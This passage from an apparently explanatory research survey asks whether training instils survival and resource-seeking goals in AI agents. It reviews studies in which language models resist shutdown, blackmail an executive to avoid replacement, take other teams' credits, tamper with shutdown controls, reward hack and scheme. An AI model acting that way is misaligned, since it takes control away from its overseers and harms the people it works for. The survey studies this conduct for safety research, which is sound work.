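OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products in which several agents work in parallel. In one Anthropic project, sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. Zhang found that neither company discloses whether it uses reinforcement learning to train this coordination. Most of the research methods in the survey train models to collaborate, but one trains an attacker against a defender.

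Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, came closer to a contest. They trained one language model in two roles, putting bugs into working software and repairing them. If a share s of the repair attempts succeeded, the reward for creating the bug was

r = −1 if the bug failed basic checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

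The model earned 0.82 points for inventing a bug that one in ten repair attempts fixed, but only 0.1 for a bug that half of the attempts fixed. It therefore had to invent harder bugs as its repairs improved, which is an autocurriculum. It learned more this way than from repairing bugs saved from earlier rounds, and its score on a standard test of real software problems rose by 10.4 percentage points.

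This was a research system, and its contest involved nothing comparable to competing for food or avoiding death. A failed repair ended only that attempt, and training updated the same parameters using experience from both roles. Ngo's mechanism would have little effect in such self-play, because neither role could earn more reward by outliving the other or by holding resources. The companies' unpublished training may contain more competition that rewards survival or holding resources.

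### Hungry agents that nobody trained to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world much like the foraging grid. They modelled it on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents that compete for resources. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled agents on a 30 × 30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move, one to stay put and 150 to have a child. It gained 50 from each item of food and died if it ran out of energy. Agents could share energy with others nearby, or kill them and take theirs.

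The researchers did not tell the agents to survive, but they explained how agents die and that killing others yields energy. They also asked the agents at every step to describe their thoughts and feelings.

When alone, agents run by every model gathered food, and GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. Some stopped when they had enough. In a world limited to 60 agents, those run by GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring.

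Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and they warned the agent that stepping into the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked (%) | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game (%) | Shared energy (%) | Went for treasure by a safe route (%) | Went for treasure through poison (%) |
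|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so the researchers probably ran six trials of each kind. GPT-4o's 83 per cent would then be five attacks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

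In the "game" version, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o then attacked much less often. They see this as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. Imitation could explain the drop at least as well, because people in stories about starvation behave differently from people playing a game. With so few trials, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

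The treasure results are also ambiguous. Agents that turned back from the poison may have put survival before the task, or they may have seen that they would probably die before they could collect the treasure. A poison that took effect only after the agent reached the treasure would have distinguished between these motives.

More importantly for Ngo's argument, the researchers prompted these models rather than training them. The agents' parameters did not change, so competition on this grid cannot have taught them anything lasting. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to human writing, which is full of reasoning about food, danger and death. The models' earlier reinforcement learning could also have contributed, but the experiment did not test versions without it.

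Fortune (2026) reports a similar explanation for a University of California study in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned from human data to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Competition for reward is unlikely to have produced this behavior, since an agent seldom gains by saving a rival.

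### Shutdown before the work is done

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would resist shutdown in a setting with no rivals or hunger. In Thorstad's account, thirteen models solved a series of mathematics problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

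Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. It resisted in 2 per cent when they said shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, built a similar test at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version:

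| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84 |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100 |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| No instruction about priority, but shutdown comes after the task | 100 |

The researchers counted any action except running the command at once as non-compliance, even just looking at a file, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in all the remaining episodes. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 episodes.

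Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation that it was unclear which instruction mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. Palisade's researchers have likewise said that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the resistance they observed.

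The version with the late shutdown resembles the test of a forager that wants only one item of food. None of the models resisted shutdown after submitting their answers. A strong desire to keep running for its own sake should have made them resist, but a weak one might not have, since they were also told to shut down.

How much the models resist depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. Palisade's attempts at clearer instructions did not remove all resistance, and they worked less well when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their version of the test.

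In the discussion of the post, one commenter argued that clear instructions don't remove a model's reason to stay on, since the model may still recognise that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal but give more weight to obeying. The research team replied that a goal a user sets in the prompt, which the user can also limit there, differs from a goal the model carries into every conversation. The commenter thought this distinction mattered less, because a model could work out each time that almost any new goal requires it to keep running. They disagree about how dangerous that would be, but both positions could hold even if training had not made survival a final goal.

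Another commenter raised an Anthropic experiment whose results are harder to attribute to an unfinished task. Models read fictional company emails and learned that a newer system was about to replace them. Most of them blackmailed an executive to prevent it, even when they had no explicit goal and had learned that their replacement shared their goals. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion that the situation was not real.

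### Taking resources to finish a job

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested models on seven simulated workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent short of money for computing could take credits from another team, and an agent whose machine was about to be switched off could tamper with the shutdown controls. Ten models each tried eight versions of every task, three times per version.

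They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and 57 of those were by two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. (Newer models have since replaced both.) The versions of the tasks differed in what the shortcut could achieve and in how the researchers presented it:

| Version of the tasks | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
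| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but official procedure is blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

These results suggest that the models were trying to complete their tasks. If they had wanted extra resources or longer survival for their own sake, they should have taken some permitted shortcuts even when these didn't help with the task, but they almost never did. Some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, involved neither survival nor resources in the ordinary sense, so the totals don't purely test for either motive.

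In one task, a team needed 500 more credits to keep a service running. When the official route was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the logs of all 86 cases and found that in 83 the model used a shortcut to try to complete the task. In 74 of these, it had tried the official procedure first.

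Clearer rules helped here too. When the researchers repeated blocked versions with the two Gemini models, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 runs.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Testing a finished model can't show which stage of training produced its behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compared versions of the same model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different stages of training. The comparison used 76 written scenarios that He and colleagues developed in 2025 to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, copying oneself, hacking and several kinds of deception. In one, the model manages a delayed project and has to report to a boss who may replace it.

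GPT-4o judged how often the answers showed the behaviour that each scenario was looking for:

| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

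More than half of the initial rise happened before this reinforcement learning began, and the final model showed the behaviour less often than the earliest version. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end.

The trend depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 88.2 per cent of them for the final model and 75.0 per cent for the earliest one. But GPT-4o judged the same percentages of answers to be free of the behaviour. The second judge therefore seems to have found almost none of the behaviour at either stage, so its agreement would not confirm the decline. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit may have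 cut off more of their answers before GPT-4o judged them.

If the decline is real, it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models more inclined to preserve themselves. It bears less on Ngo's argument, because the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check, as in mathematics and programming, where outliving a rival or gathering resources would seldom help. The results are also not broken down by type of scenario, so answers about shutdown may have changed differently from answers about deception.

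Comparing models whose training differs in content gives better evidence about causes, as Anthropic's comparison did for Claude Opus 4.8 in the vending-machine simulation. A similar experiment on resources could train two copies of one model on long programming tasks, with extra computing time raising the reward for only one copy that claims it. If that copy later claimed computing time that its task didn't need, despite clear instructions not to, training would be the likely cause. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post proposed a similar test for shutdown, in which the shutdown instruction would conflict with a drive created by further training.

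### Which motives training strengthens

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives a way to predict which motives such training would favour. It tracks *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that affect what the AI does. A pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it. To predict whether a motive will spread, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram from the AI's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after training. They then check whether an AI pursuing that motive would, in doing so, increase the pattern's influence.

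Several kinds of motive can lead an AI to earn a high reward equally well. *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or influence over what the AI does after training. *Schemers* want something that this influence would help them get, such as a world full of paperclips, so they earn reward to gain the influence. A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives that together lead to a high reward, such as passing tests when programming and pleasing the user in conversation.

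Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish resources that help an AI earn reward from resources that it might gain by being selected. Resources gathered within a programming task may be the first kind, while power in the distant future is the second. Pursuing the first kind earns the highest reward only in combination with other motives, which is also why a forager that cared only about staying alive lost out to better eaters. If training taught a language model to value computing time, we should therefore expect this to be one part of a kludge, alongside a motive to finish the program.

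Varied training makes narrow motives less useful, because the AI keeps meeting situations that none of them covers. Each time, training strengthens motives that apply more widely. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

The account also describes how a means could become an end. A schemer that earns reward to gain power later may never need to do anything else in training. The parts of the network that would determine when it stops could then weaken, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. The same could happen with resources. If collecting more always helped in training, an agent, like the maze agents that hoarded keys, would get no practice in judging when it had enough.

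Selection is only part of the prediction, because training can't strengthen a motive that hasn't arisen. Many current models finish training without learning ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that text to influence future models less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

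Another part of the account counts the many long-term goals that could make an AI a schemer. One commenter objected that such counts mean little without an explanation of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions is similar. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI's reflection on its own motives might shape them more than selection does, and that the original account largely leaves this out.

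Selection can also continue after training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a store of notes that every running copy of a model can read and change. Notes that lead copies to keep them and pass them on could become more common even if they don't help with any task. Selection would then act on the notes themselves, which could spread without any change to the network's parameters.

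## Preventing or removing a proxy goal

If training strengthens whatever motives earn reward, designers can try to prevent a proxy goal by training the agent in situations where pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. If they discover a proxy goal later, they can try to remove it with further training.

### Adding the missing situations

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to make agents run past it much less often. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents ran past it even less often when more levels had a randomly placed coin. They also calculated that even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so these agents may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

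Varying the cheese's position helped more gradually in the mazes. As the researchers enlarged the top-right region where the cheese could appear during training, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner is still a good start when the cheese is only a few squares from it.

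A few unusual levels may not be enough to prevent or remove a proxy goal, because they barely affect the average return. An agent with a proxy goal can even earn a higher average return than a less skilful agent with the right goal. If success earns 1 and failure 0, an agent whose proxy fails in 1 per cent of levels averages 0.99, while an agent that pursues the right goal but fails through mistakes in 2 per cent of levels averages 0.98.

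The share of training levels that must separate the proxy from the intended goal also varies. It was about 10 per cent for the surplus keys and the rebuilt corner maze, but only 1 per cent in a third game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. That figure depended on how the agent saw the dish, which appeared in six channels of its input while the cheese appeared in one. When the researchers gave the dish only one channel, ordinary training resisted the proxy fairly well even with very few levels that separated the two. Designers therefore can't work out from the reward alone what share of these levels they need.

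### Choosing levels by regret

Because average return hides rare failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different aim. Let V(π, θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ. Its *regret* in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and a regret of up to 1 when it is elsewhere. *Minimax regret* training adds an adversary, a program that picks levels to make the agent's regret as high as possible, while the agent learns to make it as low as possible:

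π* = arg min over π of [max over θ of G(π, θ)]

If the agent runs to the corner, the adversary would pick only levels where the cheese is not in the corner. The agent's return would drop from 0.99 to about 0, and the agent could raise it only by learning to find the cheese.

An adversary that looked only for low returns would not work, because it could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. No policy can score in such a maze, so the agent's regret is zero and it has nothing to learn there. When the researchers tried this, about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored mazes were unsolvable in most versions of the experiment, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

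Two theorems compare minimax regret with ordinary training. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. In the other levels, every policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best.

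The first theorem covers ordinary training. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The researchers prove this by constructing a policy that follows the proxy everywhere and has an average training loss of at most α, which is within the tolerance. With α and ε both at 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy would be good enough to end training, but not that training is likely to find it.

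According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum has a regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. This is because a policy that can recognise every level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary has to be able to pick any level that could occur in deployment, and it has to find the worst ones. If it falls short of finding the worst ones, the bound weakens only in proportion to the shortfall. The reward also has to be correct in rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. If the agent can't observe everything about a level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

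### Where the adversary failed

In the experiments, the adversary stored the 4,096 levels where it estimated the agent's regret was highest. A simple version could only replay levels that had already come up at random, while a more advanced one also edited them to make similar levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, both versions taught agents to go for the cheese if 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The advanced version, when given exact values for regret, still performed well in all three games with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

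To get exact values, however, the researchers needed a program that could solve every level, which designers won't have for harder tasks. The practical alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level as the best possible one. In the game with keys and chests, the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the method underestimates the best possible return and therefore the agent's regret. This result is discouraging for preventing the pursuit of resources, because this is the only one of the three games in which the proxy goal is to gather something useful.

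The adversary also can't replay a kind of level that never comes up. When training contained no distinguishing levels, agents learned the right goal only if the adversary's edits could create some, for example by swapping the numbers of keys and chests. Even otherwise successful training sometimes left squares where the agent still failed to go for the cheese. In the game with the dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, ordinary training without the adversary achieved less in 1,500 million steps than most of the regret methods did in 200 million.

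Rivals in multi-agent training also keep putting an agent in situations it handles badly, but they do so to increase their own reward. On the foraging grid, they would produce harder and harder fights over the patch, in which staying alive still increases the agent's reward. An adversary that maximised regret would instead look for levels in which staying alive reduces the agent's reward.

### Asking a language model

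In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to look for situations missing from a maze agent's training. They paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 a sample of the agent's routes. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese was always in the same area. They then put the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of its attempts, and trained a reward model on those preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

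This improved its performance in new mazes for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese had appeared during training. It didn't help when the cheese had always been in the same spot, because in those mazes the right goal and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour. GPT-4 could solve only 10 per cent of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, so a model can give useful feedback on a task it usually fails. The method still needs mazes with the cheese moved, so it is mainly useful when designers can observe an agent in such situations but have no reward function for them.

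### Making survival and resources cost something

To separate survival and resources from reward, designers would need situations in which staying alive or having more resources lowers an agent's return. These are hard to build because survival and resources are useful for most goals. An agent with spare food can usually leave it uneaten, so having it doesn't reduce the best return the agent could get. Designers therefore have to reward the agent for giving up resources or survival.

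For survival, they could train foragers, and not just test them, with the cell that gives a forager points and then kills it. With γ = 0.99, the rest of a forager's life just after a meal is worth 9.5 points of food. Suppose the forager also values staying alive for its own sake, at s points. If the cell gives 50 points, the forager steps onto it whenever s is below 40.5, so these episodes would correct only an extreme attachment to life. If the cell gives 10, the forager refuses whenever s is above 0.5, but it loses only half a point each time, so the pressure to change is weak.

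An adversary that could set the payment would choose slightly less than 9.5 + s, the largest offer the agent still turns down. The agent's regret would then be almost s. If training brought the agent's worst-case regret below ε, the agent could place a value of no more than about ε on survival for its own sake, at least in episodes like these.

The agent might instead learn from such episodes to walk to cells of a certain colour, which would not affect how it responds to an off switch. It could also learn to seek shutdown for the reward, and then provoke people into switching it off. An agent that understood training could learn that another episode always follows, so dying on the grid matters little. Designers could reduce the first two risks by varying what shutdown looks like and including many shutdowns that give no reward.

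Rewarding agents for surrendering resources could backfire. A forager that earned a point for each item it handed over would have to gather items first, so training would reinforce gathering. Designers could instead give each forager a random stock at the start and subtract points for whatever it held at the end. Gathering would then lower its return, but the forager might learn to hide its stock where the designers didn't count it, or to give items up only on grids with a collection point. Designers could also change whose success counts, since selecting reward functions by a group's total score led Wang and colleagues' agents to cooperate.

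### Teaching obedience first

The AI chief executive in Ngo's example had valued resources for most of its training before anyone tried to stop it from hoarding them. In *Multi-agent safety*, he therefore suggests teaching agents obedience during the long early phase, while they still compete in a simulated world. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many of the instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, so that only obedience correlates with reward. Some could even require actions that nobody would want an AI to take in the real world.

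He wants these commands to come very clearly and directly from humans. He argues that evolution failed to make people care about spreading their genes because the idea was too abstract to easily become a human motivation. His proposal still relies on agents applying what they learn about obedience to real tasks, but he thinks any competitive approach to safety will probably have to rely on this too.

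Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that the agents might learn to value self-preservation and resources before they learned to follow instructions. They would then only need to work out that obeying helps them survive and gain resources, much as the chief executive works out that it should feign obedience. He saw this as the inner alignment problem itself, so he didn't think it was unique to Ngo's proposal.

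Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped it would make a big difference whether a new task started 20 per cent or 99 per cent of the way through training. He added that 99 per cent was probably too low for humans, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals. He also pointed out that designers can write instructions that directly oppose the agents' early motives, while it is much harder to make a chief executive's work do so.

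In Brennan and colleagues' counting model, an agent hoards less if training in obedience starts earlier. An agent rewarded 990 times for hoarding and then 10 times for obeying would still hoard 99 per cent of the time. If the rewards for obeying had started after 200 rewards for hoarding and continued for 800, it would hoard 20 per cent of the time. But this doesn't answer Hubinger, because the model counts only what an agent does, and an agent that obeyed only to survive would produce the same counts.

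Ngo's point about conflicting instructions is a better answer. An agent that obeys only to stay alive on the grid would probably refuse an order to walk off a cliff, so training could discourage that motive by penalising the refusal. Training couldn't do the same to an agent that obeyed the order so that the designers would keep its policy. An agent can have this second motive only if it understands that it is in training, which is a reason to teach obedience before agents understand this.

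Another commenter worried that agents might obey because they know disobedience will get them killed, then stop obeying once they leave the simulation. The commenter also noted that an agent could exploit the others' obedience by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would then learn to distrust any instruction that didn't match the exact format they were used to.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the effects of early training last. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early preferences through a second round of training as long as the first. In language models, however, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that early training could shape a model's usual behaviour without protecting that behaviour from later training. All four of its models became broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training, including those that had behaved much better beforehand.

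*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports more success with rewarding beneficial traits. When later trained on bad health advice, a model that had received this training lost 0.07 to 0.16 points on three broader tests of alignment, while one that had not lost 0.27 to 0.46. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Both studies tested whether good behaviour survives harmful training, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether early obedience would prevent a desire for resources from forming.

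### Removed or only confined

Further training might remove a bad motive, or it might only teach the agent when not to act on it. Researchers have studied this in language models that show *emergent misalignment*, which means that training them on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads them to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After that, only about 0.1 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Asking the same questions in a format that resembled the code training raised the rate to 0.41 per cent (about ten answers in 2,400), compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. The later training had therefore removed nearly all of the bad behaviour.

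By contrast, when the good and bad examples were mixed together, with insecure code making up 20 per cent of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions but to 22.3 per cent of questions in the code-like format. Similarly, an agent trained on some episodes that reward hoarding and others that reward sharing might learn to share only where it saw signs that sharing would be rewarded.

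In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a related pattern. Dubiński and colleagues describe the model as still misaligned in certain contexts after later training on human feedback. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) likewise reports that the fixes didn't carry over beyond chat-like contexts. MacDiarmid's study is closer to Ngo's scenario than the others because the misalignment arose in reinforcement learning, not from copying bad examples.

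Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the behaviour is allowed, for example that it may exploit flaws in a coding task. This substantially reduced the wider misalignment. But in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with other models and data, the inoculating instruction could bring the misalignment back. GPT-4.1 trained this way on its own false answers to trivia questions gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when the instruction was repeated.

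Some methods of removal last longer than others. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. They then tried to stop it in several ways. One was to train it on correct worked answers, and another was to reward it for giving correct answers of its own. Their new method also started the model partway through its old cheating answers and rewarded it for recovering. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one:

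| Method of removal | Right after removal (%) | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples (%) | After 2,000 new examples of cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct worked answers | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| Reward, also starting from partial cheating answers | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

The new method did best here, but on a smaller model, the effect of training on correct worked answers better survived 2,000 examples of cheating. The rebounds don't prove that a hidden tendency to cheat had survived, because the original model already followed hints 26.1 per cent of the time and unrelated training may have moved it back towards its original behaviour. Nor did the treated models relearn cheating unusually fast. The first 2,000 examples of cheating had raised the original model's rate to 70.3 per cent, a bigger rise than any in the last column.

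The same idea might help with hoarding. Designers could start some episodes with a forager already guarding the patch and reward it for leaving. They would still need to check the effect on each motive separately, because a method that weakens one can strengthen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used 108 deliberately misaligned models to test methods that train a model to answer related questions in similar ways. These methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they made models more inclined to flatter users.

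None of these language model experiments tried to remove a desire for survival or resources. If retraining only confined such a desire to certain situations in Ngo's chief executive, it would be most likely to return in conditions like those of the executive's early training, such as when the company was short of money and rivals were catching up. Researchers could test this with foragers that had learned to guard the patch. They would retrain them to share on a new grid with plenty of food, then return them to the old grid and stop all learning. For comparison, they would also put foragers trained only on the new grid onto the old one. If the retrained foragers guarded the patch more than the others, the retraining had not removed the tendency.
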